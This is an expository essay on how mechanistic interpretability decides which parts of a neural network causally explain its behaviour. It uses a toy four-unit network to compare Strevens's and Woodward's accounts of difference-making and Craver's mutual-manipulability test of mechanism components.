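# Which parts of a neural network causally explain its behaviour, and how to tell them from noise

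## What is being asked when we ask which parts of a network explain its behaviour?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody chooses them individually. The finished network may translate a sentence or recognise a face while the people who trained it have little idea how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the computation inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs.

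Researchers often conclude that some part of a network explains something the network does. This is partly a claim about causes. But nearly every part of a network has some causal influence on nearly every output, so influence alone doesn't justify singling out a few parts. Researchers also need a reason to treat the rest as noise.

### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay the same once training ends, whereas activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer feed the next.

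Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token's position. This running list is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in the standard design first through attention heads and then through a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it computes how much weight to give to other positions, and adds in a mixture of what it finds there. The MLP is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. If Aₖ and Mₖ stand for what the heads and the MLP of layer k add, the stream after n layers is

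rₙ = r₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

where r₀ encodes the input tokens. Barez and colleagues regard this additive form as central to the field, because it lets an analyst divide the computation into separate contributions. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for a given input mostly reweights those contributions.) The division is less clean than the formula makes it look. Each layer computes its terms from a stream that earlier layers have already changed, so an early head affects the output both through what it adds directly and through whatever later layers do in response.

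A component is any part of a network that an analyst can alter separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual candidates: a whole layer, an MLP or attention block within a layer, a single attention head, a neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers often look in such directions for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Weights and the connections between components also count as components. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a given behaviour.

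### A network with four hidden units

It helps to have a network small enough to check by hand. This one takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Between input and output it has four neurons, or hidden units:

h1 = x1, h2 = x1, h3 = x2, h4 = x1

The output is a score,

y = h1 + h2 + 0.1·h3 + 0·h4

and the network's decision is yes if y exceeds 0.5 and no otherwise. There are only four possible inputs.

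| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | yes |

The decision is yes exactly when x1 is 1. Units h1 and h2 hold the same value and enter the score with the same weight. Unit h3 moves the score by 0.1 but never changes the decision. Unit h4 holds a copy of x1, so it matches the decision perfectly, but its outgoing weight is zero and the output doesn't depend on it. Because every fact about this network is known, two people who disagree over which units explain a yes must disagree about what an explanation requires.

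### A complete account that explains little

If both inputs are 1, all four hidden units are 1 and the score is 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 2.1. This exceeds 0.5, so the decision is yes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a record of such a computation the "straightforward explanation". For a network f and an input x with output y, it is the full trace of the computation of f(x). The trace correctly identifies the causes and is also a formal proof that f(x) = y.

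A full trace of the network's computation also explains very little. For a language model with billions of weights, the trace for a single token contains billions of multiplications, and someone who read them all would confirm the output but learn little about how the model produces outputs of that sort. Better instruments would not help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers can already observe every activation exactly, rerun any experiment, and intervene anywhere in the network. They still lack an explanation of its behaviour, roughly as a biologist could know every reaction in every cell without understanding the animal.

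*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, judges the trace a valid but poor explanation, using virtues that philosophers of science look for in explanations. The trace gives causes step by step, is accurate, and makes claims precise enough to test. But it is not simple, because it does not compress the original weights at all. It treats each input on its own, so it never connects one observation with another. It appeals to no general law and yields no new predictions. It is also easy to vary, because a small change to a single weight will typically leave the model's performance unchanged.

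The complaint about new predictions seems a little harsh, since anyone with the weights can compute the output for an untried input. The complaint about variation bears most directly on noise. Raising the weight on h3 from 0.1 to 0.2 changes none of the four decisions. The trace therefore gives the same prominence to steps the decision depends on and steps it doesn't.

A shorter account of a network does not necessarily explain it better. A zip file is shorter than the original, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that it generally helps anyone understand the contents better. A short, true summary may also fail to describe a mechanism. "Yes exactly when x1 is 1" covers all four rows of the table, but it mentions no unit and would be equally true of a network built quite differently. Researchers usually want something between the trace and the summary. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's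 whole computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. They note that it is too large to interpret directly, so analysts look for a smaller graph with only the most important components. Analysts then have to specify what those components are important for.

### Fixing what is to be explained

The explanandum is philosophers' term for the exact fact that an explanation addresses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophical accounts of how scientists discover mechanisms typically start with a careful description of the phenomenon. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to specify the explanandum precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation the explanation must capture. In the four-unit network, this precision changes which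 parts count as explaining its behaviour.

Suppose the input has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. If we want to explain the decision, h3 is irrelevant, because the decision would have been yes even with h3 at 0. If we want to explain the exact score of 2.1, a correct explanation must include h3. We could also ask why the score is 2.1 here but 2 for the input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Units h1 and h2 supply almost all of both scores, but they have the same values in both cases, so the whole difference comes from h3. If we instead ask why one input gets a yes and another that differs only in x1 gets a no, the explanation involves h1 and h2 rather than h3.

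The range of inputs also matters. With all four inputs equally likely, x2 accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the variance of the score (0.0025 out of 1.0025), and an analyst might reasonably ignore h3. If the data include only inputs where x1 is 1, the score is either 2 or 2.1 and h3 accounts for all of the variance, even though the network is the same. Research on real models divides in a similar way. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for a circuit behind a capability, defined by a dataset of queries, from work that traces how a model reaches its decision on a single query. In the first kind, a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance across the dataset, which does not guarantee that it explains any single case well.

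We also have to choose how closely the explanation must match the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build on Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at some given scale of precision, adding that one also needs a metric to define precision. They argue that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise along with the useful signal. In the four-unit network, an analyst can leave out h3 if the tolerance for errors in the score is 0.2, but not if it is 0.05. If only wrong decisions count as errors, the analyst can leave it out whatever the tolerance.

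The freedom in explaining a network lies mostly in the choice of question. Williams and colleagues hold that different ways of dividing a network into parts may suit different aims, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception, and they doubt that there is one true division to discover. But once someone has asked about the exact score at a particular input, the contribution of h3 is a fact about the network rather than a matter of taste, and h4 has no influence on the output, whatever the aim.

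### Correlation, influence and difference-making

Unit h4 does nothing, yet it explains the decision perfectly on an old statistical account of explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast with the causal kind. On that account, X explains Y if and only if learning X changes the probability of Y. Over the four equally weighted inputs, the chance of a yes is one half, but it rises to one when h4 is 1. Unit h3 does move the score, but by this standard it does not explain the decision at all, because the chance of a yes is one half whatever h3 is.

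Real networks can also carry information they do not use. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to read a property off a network's activations, but its success does not show that the network uses the property. Hu and colleagues point out that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. They also note that the category of an object is readable across much of the human visual system, although only some of those signals predict how people go on to categorise it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, therefore require more than information before they call a pattern of activations a representation. The model must use the information, so that removing it would harm performance, and unit h4 fails this test. It must also be possible to mislead the model by putting the wrong information there.

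A component has causal influence if it has any effect on the output, however small. An analyst establishes this by intervening, which means setting the component to a chosen value while the rest of the network computes as usual. When both inputs are 1, forcing h3 to 0 lowers the score from 2.1 to 2, so h3 has causal influence, but this effect does little to explain the network's decision.

A difference-maker is a component whose causal influence also matters to what is being explained, by some stated criterion. Philosophers have proposed several criteria. *Towards an Account of Complementarities and Context-Dependence* (2025) describes Michael Strevens's, which is to abstract from a detailed causal model until only the necessary factors remain. Unit h3 is a difference-maker for the score but, on any natural criterion, not for the decision. Units h1 and h2 are harder to classify because either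 would carry the score past 0.5 without the other, so a yes needs at least one of them but neither in particular. Even when everyone agrees that a component matters, it may be unclear what the component computes, because the same change in behaviour after an intervention may fit several accounts. Hu and colleagues therefore separate causal relevance from causal role.

### Three meanings of noise

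When a researcher sets part of a network aside as noise, the word may mean irrelevant detail, estimation error or remainder.

Irrelevant detail is a real causal influence that makes no difference to what is being explained. The effect of h3 is irrelevant detail if the question is why the decision was yes, but it becomes relevant if the question is about the score. Collecting more data will not make the effect go away, because it is real.

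Estimation error is variation in a measured effect that comes from sampling or from the method. It arises even though activations can be inspected exactly, because an analyst who wants a component's average effect has to choose inputs to average over. On average over the four inputs, h3 adds 0.05 to the score, but an estimate from two inputs drawn at random may be 0, 0.05 or 0.1. A larger sample narrows that spread but does less to reduce variation from the method. Hu and colleagues report that activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on a contrasting input, can give different results depending on how the analyst corrupts the input and which metric they use.

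The remainder is the part of a network's behaviour that a proposed explanation does not reproduce. An explanation of the small network that includes only h1 and h2 predicts a score of 0 or 2. It gets every decision right and misses 0.1 of the score whenever x2 is 1. That remainder doesn't matter to someone who cares only about decisions. But an explanation that includes only h1 also gets every decision right, even though it predicts a score of 0 or 1 and misses at least half of the score when x1 is 1. Most of what it misses comes from h2, which does exactly what h1 does.

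In a large network, nobody can look at a formula to see what an explanation leaves out. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may find a genuine causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the pathway they found is sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention explanations that noticeably change a model's performance when substituted for the computation they describe. Anyone who calls such a remainder noise is claiming that nothing in it matters to the behaviour being explained, and a good match on the rest of the behaviour does not establish that.

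## When does a causal influence count as a difference-maker?

Michael Strevens and James Woodward each give a criterion for difference-making in their accounts of causal explanation. Strevens starts with everything that influenced an event and removes whatever the event did not need, while Woodward asks whether changing a single factor would change the outcome. By both criteria, h4 makes no difference in the four-unit network, but the results for the other units are more complicated. The two accounts also differ on whether mentioning a detail that makes no difference is a fault in an explanation.

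### Removing what the event did not need

Strevens calls his criterion the kairetic account in *Depth* (2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it as a two-factor theory that combines causal influence with a test of explanatory relevance. Strevens takes causal influence from fundamental physics without committing to a theory of what causation is. When a rock breaks a window, an enormous number of physical influences are at work, but most affect only the exact way the glass shatters. The relevance test excludes these from an explanation of why the window broke at all.

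The test starts with a causal model, a set of true statements that together entail that the event occurs. The derivation must run from cause to effect, so inferring a cause from its effect does not count. The analyst removes every statement the entailment does not need and replaces others with weaker statements that still suffice. The philosopher Angela Potochnik explains in *Explanation and Understanding* that any factor left in a model after this procedure is a difference-maker for the event.

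A causal model of why the four-unit network outputs yes when both inputs are 1 can include the four activations, the formula for the score and the threshold of 0.5. It also needs the background fact that every unit is either 0 or 1. The table shows what happens as the analyst cuts down the statements about the units.

| Statements about the units | Scores they leave open | Does a yes follow? |
|---|---|---|
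| h1 = 1, h2 = 1, h3 = 1, h4 = 1 | 2.1 | yes |
| h1 = 1, h2 = 1, h3 = 1 | 2.1 | yes |
| h1 = 1, h2 = 1 | 2, 2.1 | yes |
| h1 = 1 | 1, 1.1, 2, 2.1 | yes |
| h2 = 1 | 1, 1.1, 2, 2.1 | yes |
| h1 + h2 > 0.5 | 1, 1.1, 2, 2.1 | yes |
| none | 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1, 2, 2.1 | no |

Removing a statement from the model is different from supposing it false. Once "h2 = 1" is removed, the model doesn't specify h2's value, so the remaining statements must entail a yes whether h2 is 0 or 1. Strevens's earlier paper *Mackie Remixed* (2007) describes the general strategy of removing a cause by some technical means and checking whether the effect still follows, rather than relying on ordinary sentences about what would have happened.

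Units h3 and h4 drop out for different reasons. Unit h4 never influenced the output, so it did not belong in a causal model. Unit h3 raised the score by 0.1, but the yes follows without it. The entailment still needs some guarantee that h3 will not lower the score enough to turn the yes into a no. With h1 and h2 both at 1, that would take a contribution of −1.5 or lower from h3, which the background fact that h3 is 0 or 1 rules out.

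The procedure can remove either "h1 = 1" or "h2 = 1", but not both. It can therefore finish with either statement, and since each unit appears in one of the finished models, both count as difference-makers. The model can be weakened further by replacing the remaining statement with the claim that the pair supplies more than 0.5. This claim follows from either statement alone, so it is weaker than both, and it still entails a yes. An analyst who accepts it has a single explanation, which attributes the yes to the pair without naming a unit. If the units are always 0 or 1, though, the claim is equivalent to "h1 = 1 or h2 = 1", and Strevens does not accept every explanation that contains an "or".

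### Cohesion and frameworks

Unrestricted weakening would produce unwanted explanations. For example, "a rock hit the window or a sonic boom shook it" entails that the window broke, and is weaker than "a rock hit the window". Strevens rules out such explanations by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways an explanation could be true must be neighbours in a space of causal processes given by fundamental physics. Impacts by slightly heavier or faster rocks are neighbours, but a rock impact and a sonic boom are not.

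In the network, "h1 is 1 or a technician overwrote the output with a yes" fails for the same reason. "The pair supplies more than 0.5" seems more acceptable, because the network adds the two units with equal weight and compares only their total with the threshold. But this is a judgement about likeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that physics or any other science provides a principled basis for such judgements. Strevens counts wings of different materials and flexibility as similar enough. But if Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock arrives at the same spot, Strevens has to treat the two throws as unlike to avoid counting Suzy's as a cause, even if the rocks have the same mass and follow nearly the same path.

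If applied strictly, the cohesion requirement could rule out any explanation in terms of units. The four-unit network could run on several kinds of chip, or someone could work it out on paper, and the physical processes that make h1 equal to 1 would then have little in common. Strevens handles such cases with frameworks, which are sets of presuppositions that an explanation relies on but does not try to explain. In Potochnik's example, a man survives a poisoning. If we take the poisoning as given, the antidote he drank makes the difference to his survival. An explanation of the network's decision can likewise take it as given that something carries out the arithmetic. Strevens accepts such explanations but ranks them below "standalone" ones, which need no framework.

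Potochnik objects to the ranking. Her main case is the Lotka-Volterra equation, which biologists use to describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together. It applies to lions and zebras and to spiders and flies, which are physically very different. On Strevens's view, the equation explains a change in numbers only within a framework that assumes one population eats the other, and an explanation that included how the eating works would be better. Potochnik sees no sign that scientists share this preference. Biologists use terms such as fitness, gene and camouflage wherever they help, and seldom try to replace them with physical detail. She also finds the argument for cohesion weak. Strevens introduced cohesion to rule out explanations that join unrelated causes with "or", and he defined it in terms of fundamental physics only because he had already decided that no other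 causal relations count. She would keep the frameworks but drop the idea that they make explanations worse.

It would be awkward for Strevens to reply that scientists ought to want the deeper explanation even if they don't, because he presents his project as "purely descriptive", a claim that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found hard to square with his methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a better defence of the concern behind cohesion. If physically different systems obey the same generalisation, it seems odd to leave this as a coincidence. But the explanation need not be that the systems are physically similar. Magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points, and physicists explain this by showing that most of the physical detail is irrelevant. For a network, an explanation is easy to find, since engineers design quite different chips to do the same arithmetic.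 An explanation of the decision in terms of units therefore doesn't look second-best merely because it leaves out the hardware.

### Whether entailment picks out the right causes

In *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, Hall (2012) attacks an earlier step in the account, the idea of a causal entailment. He imagines five neurons that either fire or stay silent. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. So E fires because of C, and A is only an unused backup.

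We can describe the system by stating that A fires, how the neurons connect, what laws they obey, and that nothing outside interferes. These statements entail that E fires, by way of D if C fires and by way of B if C doesn't. If we remove the statement that A fires, the rest no longer entail that E fires, so A appears to make a difference by Strevens's procedure.

The obvious objection is that this derivation doesn't mirror the process that actually made E fire. Hall replies that this assumes we can already tell which process that was, which the criterion should help us decide. Strevens's official definition requires laws that connect the physical state of the cause to that of the effect, and Hall argues that the model with A in it meets this requirement too. Pointing out that A was only a backup doesn't help either, because A may still influence E, for example by making it fire green instead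 of red.

Hall's repair is to rethink cohesion. He suggests that two causal processes may be alike when they fall together in whichever classification best organises our causal knowledge of a subject, rather than when they are close in fundamental physics. The route from C to E then belongs with many other cases of neurons setting each other off, and nothing comparable connects A to E. He adds that whole processes must be alike, not just their beginnings, since two nearly identical throws might differ in that one sends a rock through the window and the other misses but breaks the sound barrier. Under this repair, physics alone no longer settles what is relevant. The repair also needs a theory of what makes a classification effective, which Hall leaves unfinished. The four-unit network avoids his counterexample because no unit in it can block another, although h1 and h2 raise the related problem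 of redundancy.

### Small influences and harmless falsehoods

So far, we have dropped a factor only when the event follows without it. Strevens also allows an explanation to omit some factors that do make a difference. He holds that an explanation of Mars's exact orbit may omit the pull of the other planets, because the loss in accuracy is small and the explanation becomes more general. By the same reasoning, an analyst could explain the score of 2.1 as "about 2, from h1 and h2". This loses less than 5 per cent of the score and also covers the input where x2 is 0.

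A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Strevens gives no measure of generality, cohesion or accuracy, and so no way to decide how much of one to give up for more of another. Potochnik objects that he treats the omitted factors as contributing nothing to our understanding. If someone asks why Mars has exactly this orbit, given the pull of the sun, the whole answer is the pull of the other planets. As with h3, whether an analyst may drop a small influence seems to depend more on the question than on the size of the influence.

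Scientists also include assumptions they know to be false in their explanations. A derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, may assume that molecules never collide. Strevens explains that such idealisations do no harm because collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. The false assumption can even be informative, because it marks collisions as irrelevant. Similarly, a model of the network's decision on (1,1) might set h3 to 0 when it was really 1. The model still outputs yes, so a reader who knows the true value can see that it didn't matter.

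The four-unit network also shows a limit to this idea. A model that falsely sets h2 to 0 still gives the correct decision, because h1 is enough for a yes. A model that falsely sets h1 to 0 is also correct if h2 keeps its value. But a model that sets both to 0 wrongly gives a no. A harmless false statement about a factor therefore does not prove that the factor is irrelevant, since another factor may be enough to produce the same decision.

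### Changing a factor and asking what would happen

Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defends an interventionist account, on which one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must be unconfounded, meaning that it can change the outcome only through the variable it sets. A randomised experiment is the standard example. To explain an outcome, one gives the cause's actual value and a generalisation about how the outcome depends on the cause, which together show how the outcome would have differed had the cause been different. Woodward calls this answering a "what-if-things-had-been-different" question. For example, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

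Unit h4 fails this test for both the score and the decision. Unit h3 passes it for the score but fails it for the decision, and it fails only because it can take just two values. If someone could set h3 to 6 while h1 and h2 were 0, the score would be 0.6 and the network would output yes. One intervention that changes the outcome is enough to pass the basic test, so h3 becomes a cause of the decision if 6 counts as a possible value. An analyst who intervenes therefore has to decide which values to allow.

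Whether changing h1 affects the decision depends on h2. On the input (1,1), setting only h1 to 0 leaves the decision at "yes". If h2 were 0, the value of h1 would determine the decision. So h1 is a cause of the decision in general, even though changing it alone would have made no difference on this input.

A cause can make a difference even if some alternatives to it would have left the outcome unchanged. The philosopher Brad Weslake argues for this in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, using the case of a plant that dies because nobody waters it. The right amount of water would have saved the plant, but far too much would also have killed it. If a cause made a difference only when every alternative to it would have changed the outcome, the lack of water would have made no difference to the plant's death, which is clearly wrong. The sum h1 + h2 is a similar case. Its actual value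 is 2, and setting it to 0 would have changed the yes to a no, although setting it to 1 would not have.

Interventionism requires more than Strevens's account in one respect. The kairetic procedure can stop at "h1 = 1", because that is enough for the network to output yes. But we can't work out from "h1 = 1" alone what would happen if h1 were 0. We can if we know h2 and the rule that the network outputs yes when h1 + h2 is at least 1, and otherwise no. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) base their account of explanatory depth on this idea: a generalisation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. With Newton's theory of gravity, we can also calculate what the speed would be if the earth had a different mass or the body started much higher up, so Newton's theory explains more deeply.

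### Proportionality, specificity, stability and conditional irrelevance

The basic test is easy to pass, so many causal claims about the same event will be true at once. Several other ideas help to choose among them.

Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything relevant and nothing superfluous. His example is a pigeon that pecks only at red targets, whatever their shade. It pecks at a scarlet target. "It pecked because the target was red" seems better than "because the target was scarlet", since crimson would have worked as well. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, treats proportionality as a matter of how informative an explanation is. The scarlet claim is true but leaves out some of what the pecking depends on, and other things being equal we should prefer the claim that represents the pattern of dependence more fully. In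 the network, "because the input was (1,1)" corresponds to scarlet and "because x1 was 1" to red, since (1,0) would also have produced a yes.

A cause has specificity, or fine-grained control, to the extent that its different settings produce different states of the effect. A radio's tuning dial, unlike its on-off switch, has specific control over what comes out of the speaker. If h1 could take any value from 0 to 1, with h2 and h3 held at 0, each setting would give a different score, but the decision would change only once, at 0.5. h1 would therefore have specific control over the score but not over the decision. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) discusses how to quantify both specificity and proportionality.

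The stability of a causal relation is how far it holds when background conditions change, which is different from whether an analyst would get the same result twice. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different diets and surroundings, so that relation is fairly stable. A relation can be completely stable and still be very minor. Changing h3 from 0 to 1 adds only 0.1 to the score, but it does so whatever the other units do. The influence of h1 on the decision is less stable, because it disappears whenever h2 is 1.

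Conditional irrelevance is the strongest justification for leaving details out of an explanation. A detail is conditionally irrelevant if it can affect the outcome but makes no further difference once we know the value of some coarser variable. For example, the speed of each molecule affects the pressure of a gas, but almost any rearrangement of the molecules that preserves the temperature and volume leaves the pressure unchanged. Weslake describes a case from neuroscience in which the combined firing rate of neurons in one brain region of macaque monkeys correlates closely with the monkey's intention to reach for something. Once we know the combined rate, knowing the rates of individual neurons gives us no more information about the intention.

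The sum h1 + h2 works in this way. If we know that the sum is 1, which unit supplied it makes no difference to the score or the decision. But h3 still affects the score. *Autonomy generalised* extends Woodward's idea to such partial cases, in which a coarser variable makes some of the finer details irrelevant but not others.

### Whether interventionism favours the lowest level

If better explanations let us answer more what-if questions, then more detail always seems to help. A list of every unit and weight lets us answer whatever a summary does, and also what would happen if a particular weight were different. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) concludes that by this standard the explanations of biology or psychology are always poorer than those of physics. In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) objects to this standard on similar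 grounds and argues that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than those within it.

Franklin-Hall then argues that proportionality cannot solve this problem. Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality required each change in the cause to go with a change in the effect. Suppose the variable describing the target has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so this variable satisfies the definition just as well as "red or not red". For the network, we could use a variable whose only values are the inputs (1,1) and (0,0). This variable matches the decision perfectly but omits the other two inputs.

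Requiring the variable to cover every way in which the outcome could come about would make explanations too broad. The pigeon may also peck if someone gives it food, tickles its chin or stimulates its brain, so the best explanation would be that the target was red or one of these other things happened. Scientists don't explain things that way. Also requiring stability doesn't help, because one can include the conditions that each cause requires in the description of the cause. The resulting variable is perfectly stable because nothing remains in the background. Franklin-Hall calls this the variables problem. As long as interventionists accept anything with two values as a variable, someone can always construct one that meets their standards but explains badly. She suggests that they need to limit which variables are allowed, based either on which properties are natural or on human interests,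 and has reservations about the first option.

Woodward's reworked notion of proportionality answers part of this. Under it, explanations that use different variables can be compared, and red is better than scarlet-or-cyan, which doesn't cover crimson or green. The objection about lumping causes together also becomes much weaker. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon without changing the target, and a blindfold would stop it responding to red but not to tickling. Only an explanation that keeps colour and tickling as separate variables, rather than merging them into a single "or", can represent these facts, so it is better by Woodward's own standard.

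Woodward makes two replies to the charge that the lowest level always gives the best explanation. The first is that an explanation has to actually show how the outcome depends on its causes, and an account that exists only in principle does not do this. In the 1950s Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that describes the electrons involved. The answer may have been implicit in that theory, but nobody had yet worked it out. Woodward's second reply is that the world often makes details conditionally irrelevant, and then a coarser explanation omits nothing that bears on the outcome. He claims only that the coarser explanation is no worse than the detailed one, and he rejects Weslake's proposal that it gains depth by applying to more possible systems, including physically impossible ones.

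The first reply barely applies to the four-unit network, whose full calculation fits on one line. The second allows, but does not require, an analyst to replace h1 and h2 with their sum and ignore h3 when explaining the decision. Woodward grants that a description with needless distinctions is less economical, but he thinks it represents the dependence just as well if it also makes clear which distinctions affect the outcome. Strevens would count the mention of h3 as a defect, because a yes follows without it. His account therefore gives firmer support to the complaint that a complete trace explains too little because it includes too much, but only if we can say which alternatives are similar enough for an explanation to treat as one.

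## How much mechanistic detail belongs in an explanation?

Strevens and Woodward both start with an outcome and ask which of its causes mattered. Biologists often ask instead how a system does what it does, and answer by describing a mechanism, which is a set of parts whose activities together make up the behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a constitutive explanation because it describes what happens inside the system, whereas an etiological explanation describes what brought something about. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) uses the example of how the kidney regulates the concentration of the blood. An etiological explanation might describe how kidneys evolved, and a constitutive one how their parts work together. A proposed circuit in a neural network is a constitutive explanation.

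How the parts are arranged matters as well as which parts there are. A clock doesn't keep time if its wheels are in the wrong places, though a sandpile has the same mass however its grains are arranged.

### Which parts belong to a mechanism

If you touch the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs away. This is the main example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021). Touch-sensitive neurons, such as ALML, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which passes through other neurons to the motor neurons and then to the muscles. The worm has many other parts that contribute nothing to this. The parts that do contribute are called constitutively relevant to the mechanism. Constitutive relevance always depends on a particular behaviour, because a mechanism is always for something the worm does, not for the worm as a whole.

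Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test of constitutive relevance in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part's activity is relevant to the behaviour of the whole if each can be changed by changing the other. Neuroscientists already run experiments in both directions. They disable or stimulate a neuron and watch the animal, or they have the animal perform a task and record from the neuron.

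An experiment can easily mislead if it tests only whether a behaviour affects a part, or only whether the part affects the behaviour. Siegel and Craver point out that a brain region may become active during a memory task only because it is downstream of the regions that perform the task. Stopping someone's heart would stop them reading, but the heart is not part of the mechanism of reading, and starting to read has little effect on it. Craver counts a part as irrelevant if neither the part nor the behaviour affects the other. If only one does, his rule doesn't settle whether the part is relevant.

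### Intervening on a whole

Craver uses Woodward's notion of an intervention, a change that may affect an outcome only through the variable it sets. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to test the effect on its parts.

Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. In this movement, certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The movement can't change unless something changes in the parts that make it up, so anything that causes a change in the movement also causes a change in some of the parts. This could happen in three ways:

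- the touch changes the movement, which then changes the cells;
- the touch changes the cells, which then change the movement;
- the touch changes both, by separate routes.

Most mechanists deny that the movement causes the changes in the cells or that those changes cause the movement, because they hold that wholes and their parts do not cause each other. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. But if the touch changes the movement and the cells by separate routes, it is a common cause of both, so it is not an intervention on the movement in Woodward's sense.

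Baumgartner and Gebharter read mutual manipulability as both necessary and sufficient for being a component, and on that reading no mechanism has any components. Craver and colleagues reply that Craver offered only a sufficient condition, since he left open the cases where manipulation works in only one direction. They seem right about what Craver wrote, but their reply doesn't make the test usable, because a sufficient condition that nothing can meet cannot identify any components.

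One way out is to accept that wholes and parts cause each other, which produces causal loops between the movement of the leaf and the release of its ions. Few mechanists want this. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead treat the obstacle as evidence. An intervention is fat-handed if it changes more than its target, and they suggest that constitution best explains why interventions on a whole are always fat-handed with respect to certain parts. *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, by Şerban and Holm, describes a later version of this idea, the No De-Coupling account, on which we should infer constitution because it best explains why nobody can break the coupling between a mechanism and its components.

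### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues keep the experiments but reinterpret them. They treat the behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output, in this case from the touch on the head to the worm's retreat. Intervening on the whole then just means producing the input, which is an ordinary cause of what follows. To show that ALML belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter needs three results:

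- when the experimenter touches the head but disables ALML, the retreat fails or changes;
- when the experimenter stimulates ALML directly, the worm retreats;
- when the experimenter touches the head and the worm retreats, ALML becomes active along the way.

Together these results are meant to show that ALML lies causally between the touch and the retreat. Craver and colleagues hold that constitutive relevance is this kind of causal betweenness. Harinen (2014) had developed a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

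The activity that the experimenter produces or blocks must also be of the same kind as the activity that the touch produces, and in an overlapping range. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while the experimenter drives it with a steady train of 80 pulses a second. Both count as "activation", but the steady train doesn't show what the bursts do. The range matters because extreme stimulation can kill the neuron ALML, while brushing the worm's head makes it fire faster but can't kill it. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how much their ranges must overlap.

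A component can fail these tests and still belong to the mechanism. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one may not change it. Likewise, either h1 or h2 alone can make the four-unit network output yes, so removing one may not change the output. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle between the pedal cranks, but stimulating the bracket cannot make the bicycle move. Craver and colleagues still count the kidneys and the bracket as components, so they offer the matched experiments only as a sufficient condition for being a component.

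Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the new criterion no longer serves two purposes of the original test. The test was meant to separate components from everything else, but the new criterion doesn't cover non-components. The test was also meant to describe a relation different from causation, but a part that lies causally between input and output is an intermediate cause. They add that "causally between" is unclear, and that none of the three meanings they distinguish fits the matched experiments.

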